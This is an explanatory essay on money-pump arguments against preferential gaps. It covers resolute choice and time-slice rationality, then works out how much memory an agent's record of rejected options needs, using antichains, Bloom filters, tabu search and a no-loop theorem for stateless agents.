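1. An agent that knowingly makes both swaps ends up with the egg less a dollar when it could have kept the egg. This series is irrational.
2. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the swaps is irrational.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, it can't be the swap from the album to the egg less a dollar. The original egg is out of reach by then, and the agent doesn't prefer the album to what the trader is offering.
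4. The mistake must therefore be the swap from the egg to the album.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. So it is irrational to give up the egg even if the agent then keeps the album.

So far this only makes the agent cautious, and a cautious agent keeps its egg. But a trader can exploit the caution with a longer series, the Precaution Money Pump:

1. The agent may pay a dollar to keep the egg, and the offers end.
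2. If it refuses, it may pay two dollars to keep the egg, and the offers end.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap the egg for the album, and the offers end.
4. If it refuses a third time, it may either keep the egg for nothing or swap it for the album less a dollar.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it has a gap between its two options and might take either. If it refuses the album at the third offer, it could end up with the album less a dollar, and it couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the album. Being cautious, it would take the album. The second offer is then in effect a choice between the egg less two dollars and the album, and it might take either. So refusing to pay at the start could cost it two dollars instead of one, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less a dollar. It therefore pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg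 for nothing. If the gap survives small changes in price, the trader can repeat the scheme to extract a large sum.

The result changes if the agent follows the no-worse-than-rejected rule. By the last offer it has turned down the album, so the rule bars the album less a dollar and the agent keeps the egg. By the second offer it has turned down the egg less a dollar, so the rule bars the egg less two. If the agent refuses to pay at the start, it will therefore finish with either the egg or the album. It prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, and the album is not worse than the egg less a dollar, so the same caution that made it pay before now makes it refuse.

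Someone who wants to defend gaps can reject either principle. Accepting Sequence means rejecting Rational Decomposition, because Sequence rules out the series without ruling out any single choice in it. Gustafsson discusses an example from Rabinowicz that supports this position. An agent is undecided between one ranking that puts the album above the egg and another that puts both versions of the egg above the album. Swapping the egg for the album is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping the album for the egg less a dollar is an improvement on the second. Each swap therefore seems reasonable, but making both leaves the agent worse off on either ranking. Gustafsson replies that this position still gives the agent no guidance at any moment about where to stop. The no-worse-than-rejected rule does, because it forbids the second swap. If we take that rule as a requirement of rationality,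 however, it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected Separability. His theory of resolute choice defends sticking to a plan one has adopted. He described this as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray 1998, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*).

Jaffray asks why the later selves should cooperate. They share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier. But cooperation makes planning harder. Without Separability, an agent can't solve the last choice first and work backwards, because the right last choice may depend on what came before. Limited cooperation may also not be enough. Jaffray shows that if each self only avoids moves that belong to no good plan, chance events can still lead the selves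 to combine parts of different good plans into a bad one.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments:

| Version | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
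| Revision | Its preferences change to fit the plan | If it has to change its preferences to escape, the old ones still look irrational |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to depart from the plan | People can still depart from their plans, and a way of binding oneself would be an extra option |
| Second-Order | It gains a higher-level preference for being steadfast | Its overall preferences should already include everything it cares about |
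| Fine-Grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep it |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | Nothing seems irrational about departing from the plan |

An agent with circular preferences needs one of the more demanding versions of the rule, since it can escape the Upfront Money Pump only by refusing something it prefers. An agent with gaps and transitive preferences needs only the Conservative version, because the rule never requires it to choose against a preference. Gustafsson accepts that his objection to choosing against one's preferences doesn't apply here, and that the Conservative version would block his argument against gaps if it were a requirement of rationality.

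Gustafsson's remaining objection shows at most that the agent may depart from its plan. This is compatible with a defence of gaps, which needs only that the agent may keep to the plan. Gustafsson himself says that the Conservative version conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if we treat that version as a requirement. If the album and the egg less a dollar are both reasonable choices, an agent that always keeps the album after giving up the egg chooses reasonably every time. Sally could likewise make a habit of taking Bet 2 whenever she has refused Bet 1, without claiming that rationality requires it.

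The dispute is then about whether the agent may rely on its habit when it gives up the egg. Gustafsson says it may not. His argument for caution makes no assumptions about what the agent expects, so he holds that the swap is irrational even if the agent is certain it will keep the album. But he also allows that the rationality of a choice can depend on the agent's beliefs about its later choices. If the agent has good evidence that it will keep the album, it has good reason to think it is trading the egg for the album and nothing worse. It is then hard to see why it should guard against ending up with the egg less a dollar.

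### Rationality at a single moment

Brian Hedden defends a more radical position, time-slice rationality. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden holds that what rationality requires of someone at a given moment depends only on their state of mind at that moment, so rationality imposes no separate requirements on series of choices. Sud lists him among the critics of Acceptance.

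On this view, a loss over time need not show that anyone was irrational. Gustafsson reports that Hedden compares such a loss to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A person's earlier and later selves might fail in the same way. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, while the selves in his examples have the same preferences. Each later self also knows what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

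An agent that has forgotten its past lacks that knowledge. Suppose it has the album but doesn't know whether it ever had the egg. If it accepts the egg less a dollar, Hedden's view implies that it has made no mistake, because nothing in its present state of mind counts against the swap. Sequence, taken as a rule about what really happened, implies that the agent was wrong to complete a bad series it could not detect. That seems too harsh, which suggests that a sensible rule should refer to the record the agent can consult now, not to the past itself. If the record wrongly shows that the agent once gave up the egg, the agent will keep the album for a mistaken reason, but by its own preferences it loses nothing.

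On Hedden's view, an agent may consult a record, since what it remembers or reads is part of its present state of mind. But an agent also isn't irrational if it remembers the egg and takes the egg less a dollar anyway.

In a case Sud discusses, Annie decides on Bet 1 and her twin Anjali decides on Bet 2. Annie receives the proceeds of both bets, and Anjali shares Annie's beliefs and cares only about how much money Annie gets. If each twin refuses her bet, Annie misses out on the sure $5, just as a single person would, but Sud finds no intuitive pressure to call either twin irrational. He takes this as evidence that it matters whether one person makes both choices, whereas a strict time-slice view would treat the two cases alike.

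### Requirements and predictions

These arguments concern what rationality requires. EJT points out that writers on AI safety have instead used money pumps to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires an agent to rank all its options, a system that doesn't rank them all might still use its record of past choices to avoid losses, and EJT thinks it would have good reason to.

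Gustafsson, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar distinction. He says he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as effective ways to exploit people, so it doesn't trouble him that real people stop trading before they lose much. His premises are about what a rational agent may take into account, but a trader can profit from the Precaution Money Pump only if the agent actually ignores what it has turned down.

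A designer could train a system to disregard sunk costs, meaning losses it can no longer recover, and the training might also teach it to disregard the egg it gave up. Whether a particular system behaves this way depends on its design and training, and can't be inferred from Decision-Tree Separability.

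## What the agent has to record

Under the no-worse-than-rejected rule, the agent's record is a list of options it has turned down. The agent has to include the relevant options, describe them well enough to compare with later offers, and remove entries that no longer apply. The length of the list depends on the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that can rank all its options may need no list, while one with many goods it can't rank against each other may need an entry for each.

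### What counts as turning down

In EJT's proof, the agent has to record the offers it refused, the goods it traded away, and anything it could have taken at an earlier choice but passed up to move on to a later choice. We can extend this record to every outcome the agent could have reached by choosing differently.

In Elga's example, when the agent refuses Bet 1, the sure $5 from taking both bets also goes on the longer list. Refusing Bet 2 as well would leave the agent with nothing, which is worse than $5, so the rule now requires the agent to take Bet 2.

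The list should leave out options that the agent discovers only after it can no longer reach them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the rule for agents that discover new options ignores these, because counting them could leave the agent with no permitted choice. Suppose an agent gives up the egg, then hears that everyone who kept an egg got a $10 bonus. It must now choose between an egg and an egg minus a dollar. Both are worse than an egg with the bonus, so the rule would bar both if the egg with the bonus were on the list.

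Losses the agent did not choose should stay off the list for the same reason. Ines swapped the egg for the album, paid a one-dollar tax and then had to choose between the two items, each now a dollar worse. If paying the tax counted as turning down the untaxed album, her list would contain both the egg and the album, and she could take neither item.

### How the agent tells options apart

An entry has to describe whatever the agent cares about. In the discussion of his post, EJT gives the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is paying to end up with the flavour it started with, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. We therefore need to know what the agent's preferences are about before we can tell which entries to compare.

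Money complicates the record even when the agent's preferences are clear. Suppose an agent has $100 in the bank when it swaps the egg for the album, and it records "the egg and $100". It then earns $50 in wages. A trader offers to swap the egg back for a $10 fee, which would leave the agent with the egg and $140. That is better than the recorded option, so the rule allows the trade. But if the agent had never traded, it would now have the egg and $150. The rule misses this $10 loss because the wages more than cover it.

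To avoid this, the agent should compare an offer with what it would have now if it had taken the recorded option. The easiest way is to record the item and count only money that changes hands in trades. The entry then becomes "the egg, no fees paid", which is better than "the egg, $10 in fees paid". Under this method, Ines can now take either item, because she would have paid the tax whichever one she held, so it no longer counts against the egg.

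The agent has to treat dates the same way. An agent that dislikes waiting prefers an egg today to an egg tomorrow. If its entry keeps today's date, the rule will stop it from ever taking the egg back, even for free. Instead, it should compare tomorrow's egg with the egg it would still have tomorrow if it had never traded.

### When an entry expires

New information can also make an entry misleading. Suppose an agent that cares only about its average winnings turns down $40 for a ticket that pays $100 or nothing on a coin toss. This is sensible, because the ticket is worth $50 on average. The ticket then loses, and someone offers $39 for it anyway. The rule bars the agent from either taking the $39 or keeping the worthless ticket, because both are worse than the $40 it turned down.

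A commenter raised a case like this, and EJT amended the rule to apply only "given that no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime". Under the amended rule, the agent may take the $39. It ends up with less than the $40 it could have had, but EJT attributes this to bad luck and sees no reason for the agent to change its preferences.

Read literally, the amendment removes too much. Suppose an agent has swapped the egg for the album and then sees a weather forecast. The forecast has resolved some uncertainty, so the agent would be free to accept the egg less a dollar. The commenter suggested instead that the agent first follow any strict preference it has and consult the record only if that leaves the choice open. The agent would then take the $39, since it prefers $39 to a worthless ticket, and the egg would stay on its list regardless of the forecast. The agent could also note beside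 each entry any gamble it took instead, and delete the entry when it learns how that gamble turned out.

The agent's preferences may also change. If an entry describes the option itself, and not just a verdict such as "never accept this", the agent can make the comparison again, but it has to use its new preferences. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that store information about their users, includes cases in which an outdated memory affected an agent's answer even though the agent recognised the newer one, so better recall alone would not solve the problem. The paper recommends that such systems check whether a memory applies to the present task and suppress preferences that a later update has replaced.

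### Why only the best rejected options matter

If an agent's preferences are transitive, it can delete most of its list of rejected options without changing what the rule allows. Suppose it has turned down both *r* and *s*, and *r* ≻ *s*. Any option *x* that *s* bars must satisfy *s* ≻ *x*. By transitivity *r* ≻ *x*, so *r* bars *x* too, and the agent can delete *s*.

The agent can repeat this until it prefers no option on the list to any other. If it is indifferent between two of the remaining options, it can delete one, because each bars everything the other does. There is then a gap between every two options left. Such a set is called an antichain, and the size of the largest antichain is the width of the ordering. The list therefore never has to be longer than the width, however many offers the agent has turned down.

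Suppose an agent trades eggs, albums and paintings with various sums of money attached, and no sum is large enough to make it rank one kind of item against another. However many offers it receives, it needs to remember at most three items: the best egg, the best album and the best painting it has turned down.

An agent without transitive preferences can't shorten its list this way. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, and it has turned down both A and B. If it deletes B because A is better, nothing left on the list bars C. Even if an agent's preferences are transitive, a shortened list fits only the preferences used to shorten it. If the agent deletes *s* because it prefers *r*, and later comes to prefer *s* to *r*, it will have deleted the option it now needs on the list.

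If the agent has a full ranking of its options, the width is one. If it can also keep what it holds whenever it likes, the rule never bars a trade the agent would otherwise make, so the agent only needs to record what it currently holds.

An agent with gaps can also do without a list if it follows the keep-unless-better rule, which Mandler describes as a shield against harm. But then it misses the better egg in the SWEETENING CASE.

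### A lower bound

No other format can always do better than the list. Suppose there are *n* unrelated goods G₁, …, Gₙ, each with a soured version that costs the agent a dollar. The agent prefers each good to its own soured version but can't rank versions of different goods against each other. It starts with an album, which it can't rank against any of them.

A trader offers the agent some of the goods in their original versions, and the agent refuses them all. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, from none of the goods to all of them. For any two different selections, at least one good, Gᵢ, belongs to only one of them. If the trader then offers the soured version of Gᵢ for the album, the rule bars the trade after the selection that includes Gᵢ, because the agent has turned down Gᵢ, and allows it after the other.

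If the agent's memory were in the same state after both selections, the agent would treat the two offers alike. It would either risk a forbidden trade in one case or always refuse a permitted one in the other. To avoid both, it must tell all 2ⁿ histories apart. A bit is one yes-or-no mark, and *k* bits can distinguish 2ᵏ cases, so the agent needs at least *n* bits. In this example *n* bits are also enough, because the agent can keep one mark for each good.

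The proof applies to an agent that stays willing to make every permitted trade. An agent that always keeps the album needs no memory to obey the rule.

An established way to measure a rule's complexity is to count the conditions a decision-maker must be able to tell apart. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, models the decision-maker as an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The complexity of a choice rule is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out. The no-worse-than-rejected rule needs at least 2ⁿ states for *n* unrelated goods, so each additional good doubles this minimum.

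### A grid of a hundred chairs

Most goods are related to some extent, which makes the record smaller. Suppose an agent trades chairs, each scored from 1 to 10 for comfort and for style, so there are 100 possible pairs of scores. The agent prefers one chair to another if the first scores at least as high on both qualities and higher on at least one. It has a gap between two chairs if one is more comfortable and the other more stylish.

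Distinguishing *N* cases takes log₂ *N* bits, so recording which of the 100 chairs the agent holds takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Recording all the chairs it has turned down takes 100 bits, one for each chair.

The list of best rejected chairs is much smaller. A method from *Antichain polynomials of products of chains and minuscule posets* (2026) gives the number of possible lists. Suppose a list contains *r* chairs. No two can have the same comfort score, because the agent would then prefer the more stylish one, and no two can have the same style score either. So we choose *r* of the ten comfort scores and *r* of the ten style scores. There is only one way to pair them up, with the most comfortable chair the least stylish, and so on. If C(10, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from ten, the number of lists of length *r* is C(10, *r*)². For two chairs this is 45², or 2,025.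 Adding up all lengths from zero to ten gives

C(10, 0)² + C(10, 1)² + … + C(10, 10)² = 184,756,

and log₂ 184,756 is about 17.5.

A practical way to store such a list is to shade every chair on the grid that is on the list or worse than something on it, then record the edge of the shaded area. The edge runs from one corner of the grid to the opposite one in 20 steps, ten across and ten down. One bit records the direction of each step, so the list takes 20 bits instead of 17.5.

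| What the agent stores | Bits |
|---|---|
| The chair it holds | 6.6 |
| The best chairs it has turned down, in the most compact code | at most 17.5 |
| The same chairs, as the edge of a shaded area | 20 |
| The same chairs, written out one by one | up to 66 |
| A mark for every chair it has turned down | 100 |

The agent could use slightly less memory, because different lists sometimes bar the same chairs. If it has turned down a chair that scores 2 for comfort and 2 for style, the rule bars the chairs that score 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 1. Adding a chair that scores 1 and 3 to the list bars nothing new. There are 26,797 different sets of barred chairs, so recording only the set takes about 14.7 bits.

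If the agent can always keep the chair it holds, it can also store that chair and the list together. It has never seen a chair it prefers to its present one, so the present one is always among the best chairs it has seen. The agent can store that set and mark which member it holds. There are 923,780 ways to do this, so the record takes 19.8 bits, compared with 24.1 for storing the two separately. However, the agent then deletes rejected chairs that are worse than the one it holds, and it would need those entries if a thief took its chair.

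The savings shrink as the number of qualities grows. *On the cartesian product of well-orderings* (2022) restates the classic result that the options whose scores add up to the middle total form one of the largest antichains. On the grid, these are the ten chairs whose scores add up to 11. With a third quality, also scored from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 chairs, and a list may need 75 entries. With ten yes-or-no qualities, there are 1,024 chairs, and a list may need 252 entries. Any selection from those 252 is a possible list, so telling all the lists apart takes at least 252 bits.

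### Storing a destination

An agent that follows the whole-plan rule and knows all its offers in advance needs less memory. If no outcome depends on chance, it only has to remember the result it is aiming for. On the grid that takes 6.6 bits, no matter how many chairs it passes on the way.

Chance events increase the memory this takes. If 20 coin tosses come before the agent's final choice, they could fall in more than a million ways, and the plan may need a separate answer for each. The agent could instead recompute its answers as it goes along, but then it needs a record of what it has passed up.

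### Bloom filters

An agent that allows occasional mistakes can store a long list in less space. One method is the Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom devised in 1970. The filter consists of a row of bits, all initially zero, and several hash functions. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a description into a number that looks random but is always the same for that description. To add an item, the agent uses the functions to pick several positions in the row and sets those bits to one. To check for an item, it looks at the positions the functions pick for that item. If any bit there is still zero, the agent has never added the item.

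If the bits at an item's positions are all one, the item is probably on the list. Suppose the row has 16 bits and there are two hash functions. The egg sets positions 3 and 11, and the painting sets positions 7 and 14. A boat that belongs at positions 3 and 14 will then appear to be on the list, although the agent has never seen a boat. Despite such false alarms, the filter always recognizes an item that is on the list.

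With the best choice of settings, a filter needs about

1.44 × log₂(1/ε)

bits for each item, where ε is the chance of a false alarm. That is 9.6 bits for a chance of 1% and 14.4 bits for 0.1%. The length of the item's description makes no difference. If the agent has turned down 1,000 products out of a billion, a plain list of product numbers takes about 30,000 bits, while a filter with a 1% error rate takes 9,600.

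A filter checks whether two options are the same, which suits the no-return rule. Under the no-worse-than-rejected rule, the agent has to find out whether anything on the list is better than the offer. It therefore has to check the filter for every option it prefers to the offer, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the offer is a chair that scores 5 on both qualities, there are 35 better chairs. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁵, or about 30%. Bringing that back down to 1% would take about 17 bits per item, or 170 bits for a list of ten chairs, which is more than the 100 bits needed for the full list. Filters make sense when there are very many possible options and only a few are better than any given offer.

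If an agent has transitive preferences and can always keep what it has, it can limit the harm from false alarms by checking the filter only when there is a preferential gap between the offer and what it holds. The rule never makes such an agent refuse something it strictly prefers, so it can accept any better offer without checking. A false alarm then makes it refuse only a swap it had no preference for. It may miss a better offer that would have followed the swap, but it suffers no strict loss.

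The filter also gives more false alarms as it fills up. One designed for 1,000 items at a 1% error rate gives false alarms about 16% of the time with 2,000 items and 83% of the time with 5,000. A trader could cause this on purpose by making thousands of offers that the agent can't rank. The agent would then refuse nearly every swap that its preferences did not require, as if it were following the keep-unless-better rule. This is safer than forgetting old choices, as an agent that records only recent ones does. The agent can't delete old entries from a standard filter, because each bit may belong to several items. Some variants allow deletion, which an agent needs if its entries expire.

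### Narrowing the agent's values

An agent can also store its past choices by changing its values. When its utility functions disagree about two options and it chooses one, it can discard every function that ranks the other higher. If it swaps the egg for the album, every remaining function ranks the album at least as high as the egg, and therefore above the egg minus a dollar. The agent will then refuse the second swap in the SOURING CASE without checking a list of past choices.

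Suppose each function scores a chair as

*w* × comfort + (1 − *w*) × style,

and the agent starts with every weight *w* from 0 to 1. It holds a chair that scores 6 for comfort and 6 for style, and swaps it for one that scores 3 and 8. The new chair is worth 8 − 5*w* and the old one is worth 6, so the agent keeps only the weights up to 0.4. All it has to store is the lowest and highest weight still allowed. Comparisons between chairs on the grid can set these limits at only 55 values besides 0 and 1, so the two together take fewer than 11 bits.

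Unfortunately, the agent has now settled many other choices too. Suppose it uses the same weights to choose between two hotels, one scoring 9 for comfort and 2 for style, and the other 4 for comfort and 7 for style. The first is better only if *w* is above 0.5, so the agent must now take the second. The no-worse-than-rejected rule would have allowed either hotel, because neither is worse on both qualities than the chair the agent gave up. Elga's objection to narrowing an agent's beliefs also applies here, since swapping one chair for another is no evidence about how much comfort matters in a hotel.

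Narrowing also closes the gap between the egg and the album, which the rule leaves open, because the agent discards every function that ranks the egg higher. The agent then can't reopen the gap when an entry should expire, unless it keeps a copy of the functions it discarded.

The record is small because the functions are simple. If the agent allowed any function that gives better chairs higher values, one swap would reveal much less about its other choices, and hotels could have their own functions. But two numbers would no longer describe which functions were left, so the agent would again have to store a list of the comparisons it had made.

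### Whether the memory is worth its cost

A commenter on EJT's post objected that such a rule uses resources, including memory, that the agent might use elsewhere to get better results faster. The commenter used to flip a coin whenever thinking a decision through seemed likely to be worse than getting it wrong. The commenter thought memory was valuable mainly because it lets an agent learn from its mistakes and get better at knowing what it wants.

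By the lower bound, an agent that trades a million unrelated goods needs at least a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which a computer can easily store. Recognising options, keeping entries up to date and comparing them with each new offer could take far more computing resources. Whether the record is worth keeping depends on the expected loss it prevents. If one trader in a thousand offers a worse version of something the agent gave up, and accepting would lose the agent a dollar, the record saves at most a tenth of a cent per trader on average.

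Filling the gaps also has drawbacks. Another commenter suggested that a highly intelligent system might accept gaps because a complete set of preferences would take too much computation. On the grid, 2,025 of the 4,950 pairs of chairs are unranked. An agent could rank them all by choosing a single weight for comfort, which takes almost no memory. But it would then have preferences it had no reason to adopt, and it would pay for trades based on them.

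Salant works out which rules are best for a decision-maker who wants high utility but also wants to use few states. The best rules are satisficing rules, which accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Which options they accept depends on what the decision-maker has already seen, and they favour options that come early or late in a sequence. Salant's model starts from a utility function, so it does not cover agents with gaps, but it supports the commenter's point that the best rule can change when the decision-maker also wants to use little memory.

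People seem to economise on memory in this way. *Complexity and Procedural Choice* reports an experiment with bandit tasks, in which a person chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards and learns from the results. The best strategy required participants to track a moderate number of states. Most used simpler strategies with fewer states, which often earned less. When a computer tracked and organised past events for them, they switched to the best strategy, even though it was as complex as the task allowed.

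## What happens with too little memory, or none

The simplest way to save memory is to remember only the last *k* options given up. Suppose an agent does this while following the no-return rule, and ignores small differences in money when it checks its list of those options. In the CYCLE it pays for C and records A, then pays for B and records C. If *k* is 2, A is still on the list when the trader offers it again, so the agent refuses. If *k* is 1, recording C has erased A, so the agent buys A back and the trader can start again.

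In a cycle of *L* goods, the agent gives up *L* − 1 of them before the trader offers the first one again. That good is then the oldest entry, so the record stops the cycle only if

*k* ≥ *L* − 1.

If the record is one entry too short for that cycle, the agent pays all *L* fees in every round, just as it would with no record. A trader who knows *k* can therefore look for a cycle of *k* + 2 goods in the agent's preferences.

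The trader may not need a longer cycle of preferences. Suppose *k* is 2 and the agent has just reached B, with A and C on its list. The trader offers to swap an umbrella for B at no charge. The agent has no preference between them and accepts, so B goes on the list and A drops off. If the agent prefers A to the umbrella by more than a dollar, it will now pay to get A back. If the list also includes offers the agent refused, the trader can remove A without a swap by offering a pebble and then a paper clip. After the agent refuses both, they are the only items on the list.

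An agent with transitive preferences can protect its list against pebbles by deleting any entry that is worse than another, but harmless swaps can still push an item off the list. Suppose such an agent follows the no-worse-than-rejected rule with a list of two. It swaps its egg for an album, the album for a painting, and the painting for the same album, all for free. Its list now contains the album and the painting but not the egg, so the agent may accept the egg less a dollar.

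The agent can fix this by leaving the item it holds off the list and never listing an item twice. It then needs only *n* − 1 entries for *n* kinds of goods that it can't rank against each other, one for the best version of each kind it isn't holding. With fewer entries, a trader can lead it through all *n* kinds and make each one a dollar worse on each round, as long as the agent still can't rank the kinds against each other after the price changes.

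### Short lists in tabu search

Engineers use short lists like these to keep computer searches from returning to the same solutions over and over. *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) describes a method for problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. A basic search starts with any tour and makes small changes that shorten it, stopping when no small change helps. A much shorter tour may still exist. Tabu search instead continues with the best change available, even if that makes the tour longer. The next step could easily undo this change, so the method keeps a list of recent changes and forbids reversing them.

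Battiti, Brunato and Mascia (2007) work through a tiny example. The search moves between strings of three bits by flipping one bit at a time, and looks for the string with the lowest cost, where the cost is

b₁ + 2b₂ + 3b₃ − 7b₁b₂b₃.

The search starts at 000, which has a value of 0. Its lowest-valued neighbour is 100, with a value of 1. The lowest-valued neighbour of 100 is 000, so a search without a list of past moves alternates between the two forever. If the search may not flip the same bit twice in a row, it has to go from 100 to 110, which has a value of 3, and from there it finds the best string, 111, with a value of −1.

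One entry is enough here, but a longer list can still allow longer cycles. Suppose each flipped bit stays frozen for the next *T* steps. The first *T* + 1 steps must then flip *T* + 1 different bits, and the search must flip them all back to return to its starting string, so a cycle takes at least 2(*T* + 1) steps. In one artificial test, the strings have 32 bits, *T* is 10, and the value being minimized rises with every bit that differs from the starting string. The search flips 11 bits, flips them back, and repeats this 22-step cycle indefinitely.

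According to Glover, a search can fully rule out cycles only by checking whether it has visited each solution before, which generally takes more memory and effort than is convenient. A complete record can also leave the search with no allowed moves. Battiti and colleagues ran a search on four-bit strings that never visited the same string twice. It reached 15 of the 16 strings and then stopped, because it had already visited every neighbour of the last one. With 20-bit strings, it got stuck after visiting 11% of them. A trading agent that can keep what it holds is better off, since it can stop trading.

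In early applications, Glover found that lists of 5 to 12 entries worked well, usually around 7, whatever the size of the problem. Later travelling-salesman experiments needed much longer lists, whose length depended on the number of cities. A longer list prevents more cycles but also forbids more good moves. Glover's method therefore allows a forbidden move if its result is good enough compared with earlier ones. An agent that follows the no-return rule could use a similar exception to take back the egg when it comes with an extra dollar.

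If every move is forbidden, the method cancels the oldest prohibitions first. Doing the same in the CYCLE would give a permitted option to an agent that the no-worse-than-rejected rule has left with none. But the oldest entry there is A, so the agent would buy A back, which is what the trader wants.

Battiti and Tecchiolli's *The Reactive Tabu Search* (1994) adjusts the length of the list automatically. The search starts with a short list, lengthens it whenever it returns to an earlier solution, and shortens it after a long period without repeats. If it repeats too many solutions too often, it makes a series of random moves to escape. This does not save memory, because the search has to store every solution it has visited to detect repeats, but Battiti and colleagues report that a few bytes per step are enough in practice.

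Short lists work well in these searches partly because repeating a solution wastes only computing time, and nobody designs the problem to defeat the list. A trader, however, can plan his offers around the length of the agent's list.

### Counting fees

A trading agent can treat its mounting fees as a warning sign, which takes less memory than detecting a repeated option. It could store a single number, the total fees it has paid, and refuse any swap that would take the total above a limit. This caps its fees however long the cycle is and whatever the trader inserts into it, and the agent doesn't have to recognise any goods. If every fee is $1 and the limit is $100, the total can take 101 values, which fit in seven bits.

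The counter includes money spent on good purchases as well as wasted fees. After 100 worthwhile upgrades at a dollar each, the agent has reached its limit and must refuse the next one. It could reset the counter every month, but a trader could then take $100 a month for as long as the agent kept trading. The counter also doesn't record harm other than lost money, such as a scratch on the egg.

An agent with transitive preferences could instead keep one permanent entry in memory, the option it started with, and refuse anything strictly worse. It would have to count the fees it had already paid as part of every later option. Suppose again that the egg scores 100 on both of the agent's utility functions, the album scores 110 and 90, and a dollar is worth one point on each. The agent might pay $9 for the album, but the album less $10 scores 100 and 80, which is strictly worse than the egg. A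 trader who charges whole dollars can therefore take at most $9 by trading the agent back and forth between the album and a painting that scores 90 and 110. The agent can lose more when an option's two scores are further apart. With an album that scores 150 and 50, for example, the trader could take up to $49.

### When a stateless agent is safe

Suppose the agent keeps no record, and its answer to an offer is completely determined by what it holds, what the trader offers and the price. Suppose also that there are finitely many goods and that every swap costs something. A paid cycle is a series of offers that brings the agent back to a good it held before, with less money. The agent can avoid paid cycles if and only if the trades it would accept contain no loop.

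The proof uses a graph with a point for each good and an arrow from X to Y if the agent would pay some price to swap X for Y.

1. Suppose the arrows form a loop. A trader can offer those swaps in order, and the agent will accept them all. When it returns to its first good, it has no way to tell the second round from the first, so it goes round again for as long as its money lasts.
2. Suppose there is no loop. Start at any good and follow the arrows. You never reach the same good twice, and there are only finitely many, so you must come to a good that no arrow leaves. Give this good the highest number and remove it from the drawing. Then do the same with the remaining goods, counting down.
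3. When a good receives its number, every good it points to already has a higher one. Each trade the agent accepts therefore takes it to a higher number, and it can never return to a good it has left. With *n* goods, it makes at most *n* − 1 swaps.

Computer scientists call this numbering procedure topological sorting. Wentworth's earlier essay *Why Subagents?* uses it to give an agent with gaps a "weak" utility function. Allowing free swaps changes the result only a little. A loop of only free swaps does no harm, so all the goods in it can share a number, but a loop with even one paid swap is dangerous.

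The proof assumes that the agent's answers don't depend on its bank balance. If the agent checks its balance before each trade, it has something like a fee counter, even though it stores nothing itself. The agent also needs to know what it is holding. If it saw only the offer, it could safely pay for at most one good, because an agent that would pay for an egg and for an album, whatever it held, would keep paying to swap one for the other.

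A safe stateless agent gives up the freedom to choose differently on different occasions. With a record of its past choices, an agent that has a gap between the egg and the album can pay a dollar to swap the egg for the album one year, and pay a dollar to swap a different album for an egg in another year. A safe stateless agent can accept at most one of those two trades and must refuse the other every time.

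This restriction becomes severe as the number of goods grows. With two goods, three of the four possible ways to answer the two paid offers are safe. With three goods, 25 of the 64 possible sets of answers are safe. With five, 29,281 of the 1,048,576 sets are safe, or less than 3%. So an agent whose answers don't follow some ordering is very likely to have a loop.

The theorem does not require the agent to fill its gaps, because the agent can refuse to trade in either direction. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone, but never trades pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. Because it makes neither trade, its behavior fits a full ranking with either topping above the other. Whichever ranking we choose, though, the agent would still refuse to trade the lower-ranked topping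 for the higher-ranked one.

### Extending the theorem to agents with some memory

*Why Subagents?* also shows how to treat an agent whose choices depend on its past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if they came from Washington, but Boston to New York if they came from Philadelphia. We can split "New York" into two states, one for each route, and do the same for any other place where history matters. The person's choice then depends only on the present state.

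The no-loop theorem applies to agents with limited memory if we treat each combination of a good and a memory state as one point. With *n* goods and *b* bits of memory, there are at most *n* × 2ᵇ points. If some series of offers includes a paid swap and returns the agent to the point where it started, a trader can repeat the series without limit. If no such series exists, the agent pays for at most *n* × 2ᵇ − 1 swaps in its life. So any agent with a fixed amount of memory, a fixed set of goods and fixed answers is either open to unlimited losses or will eventually stop paying for swaps, though extra memory can delay when it stops.

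One participant in the discussion of *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* defended the memoryless case as a toy problem that still shows whether we should describe an agent as having a preference ordering. In this toy problem, an agent that avoids paid cycles makes trades that fit an ordering. But the proof assumes both that the agent avoids losses and that it always answers the same offer the same way.

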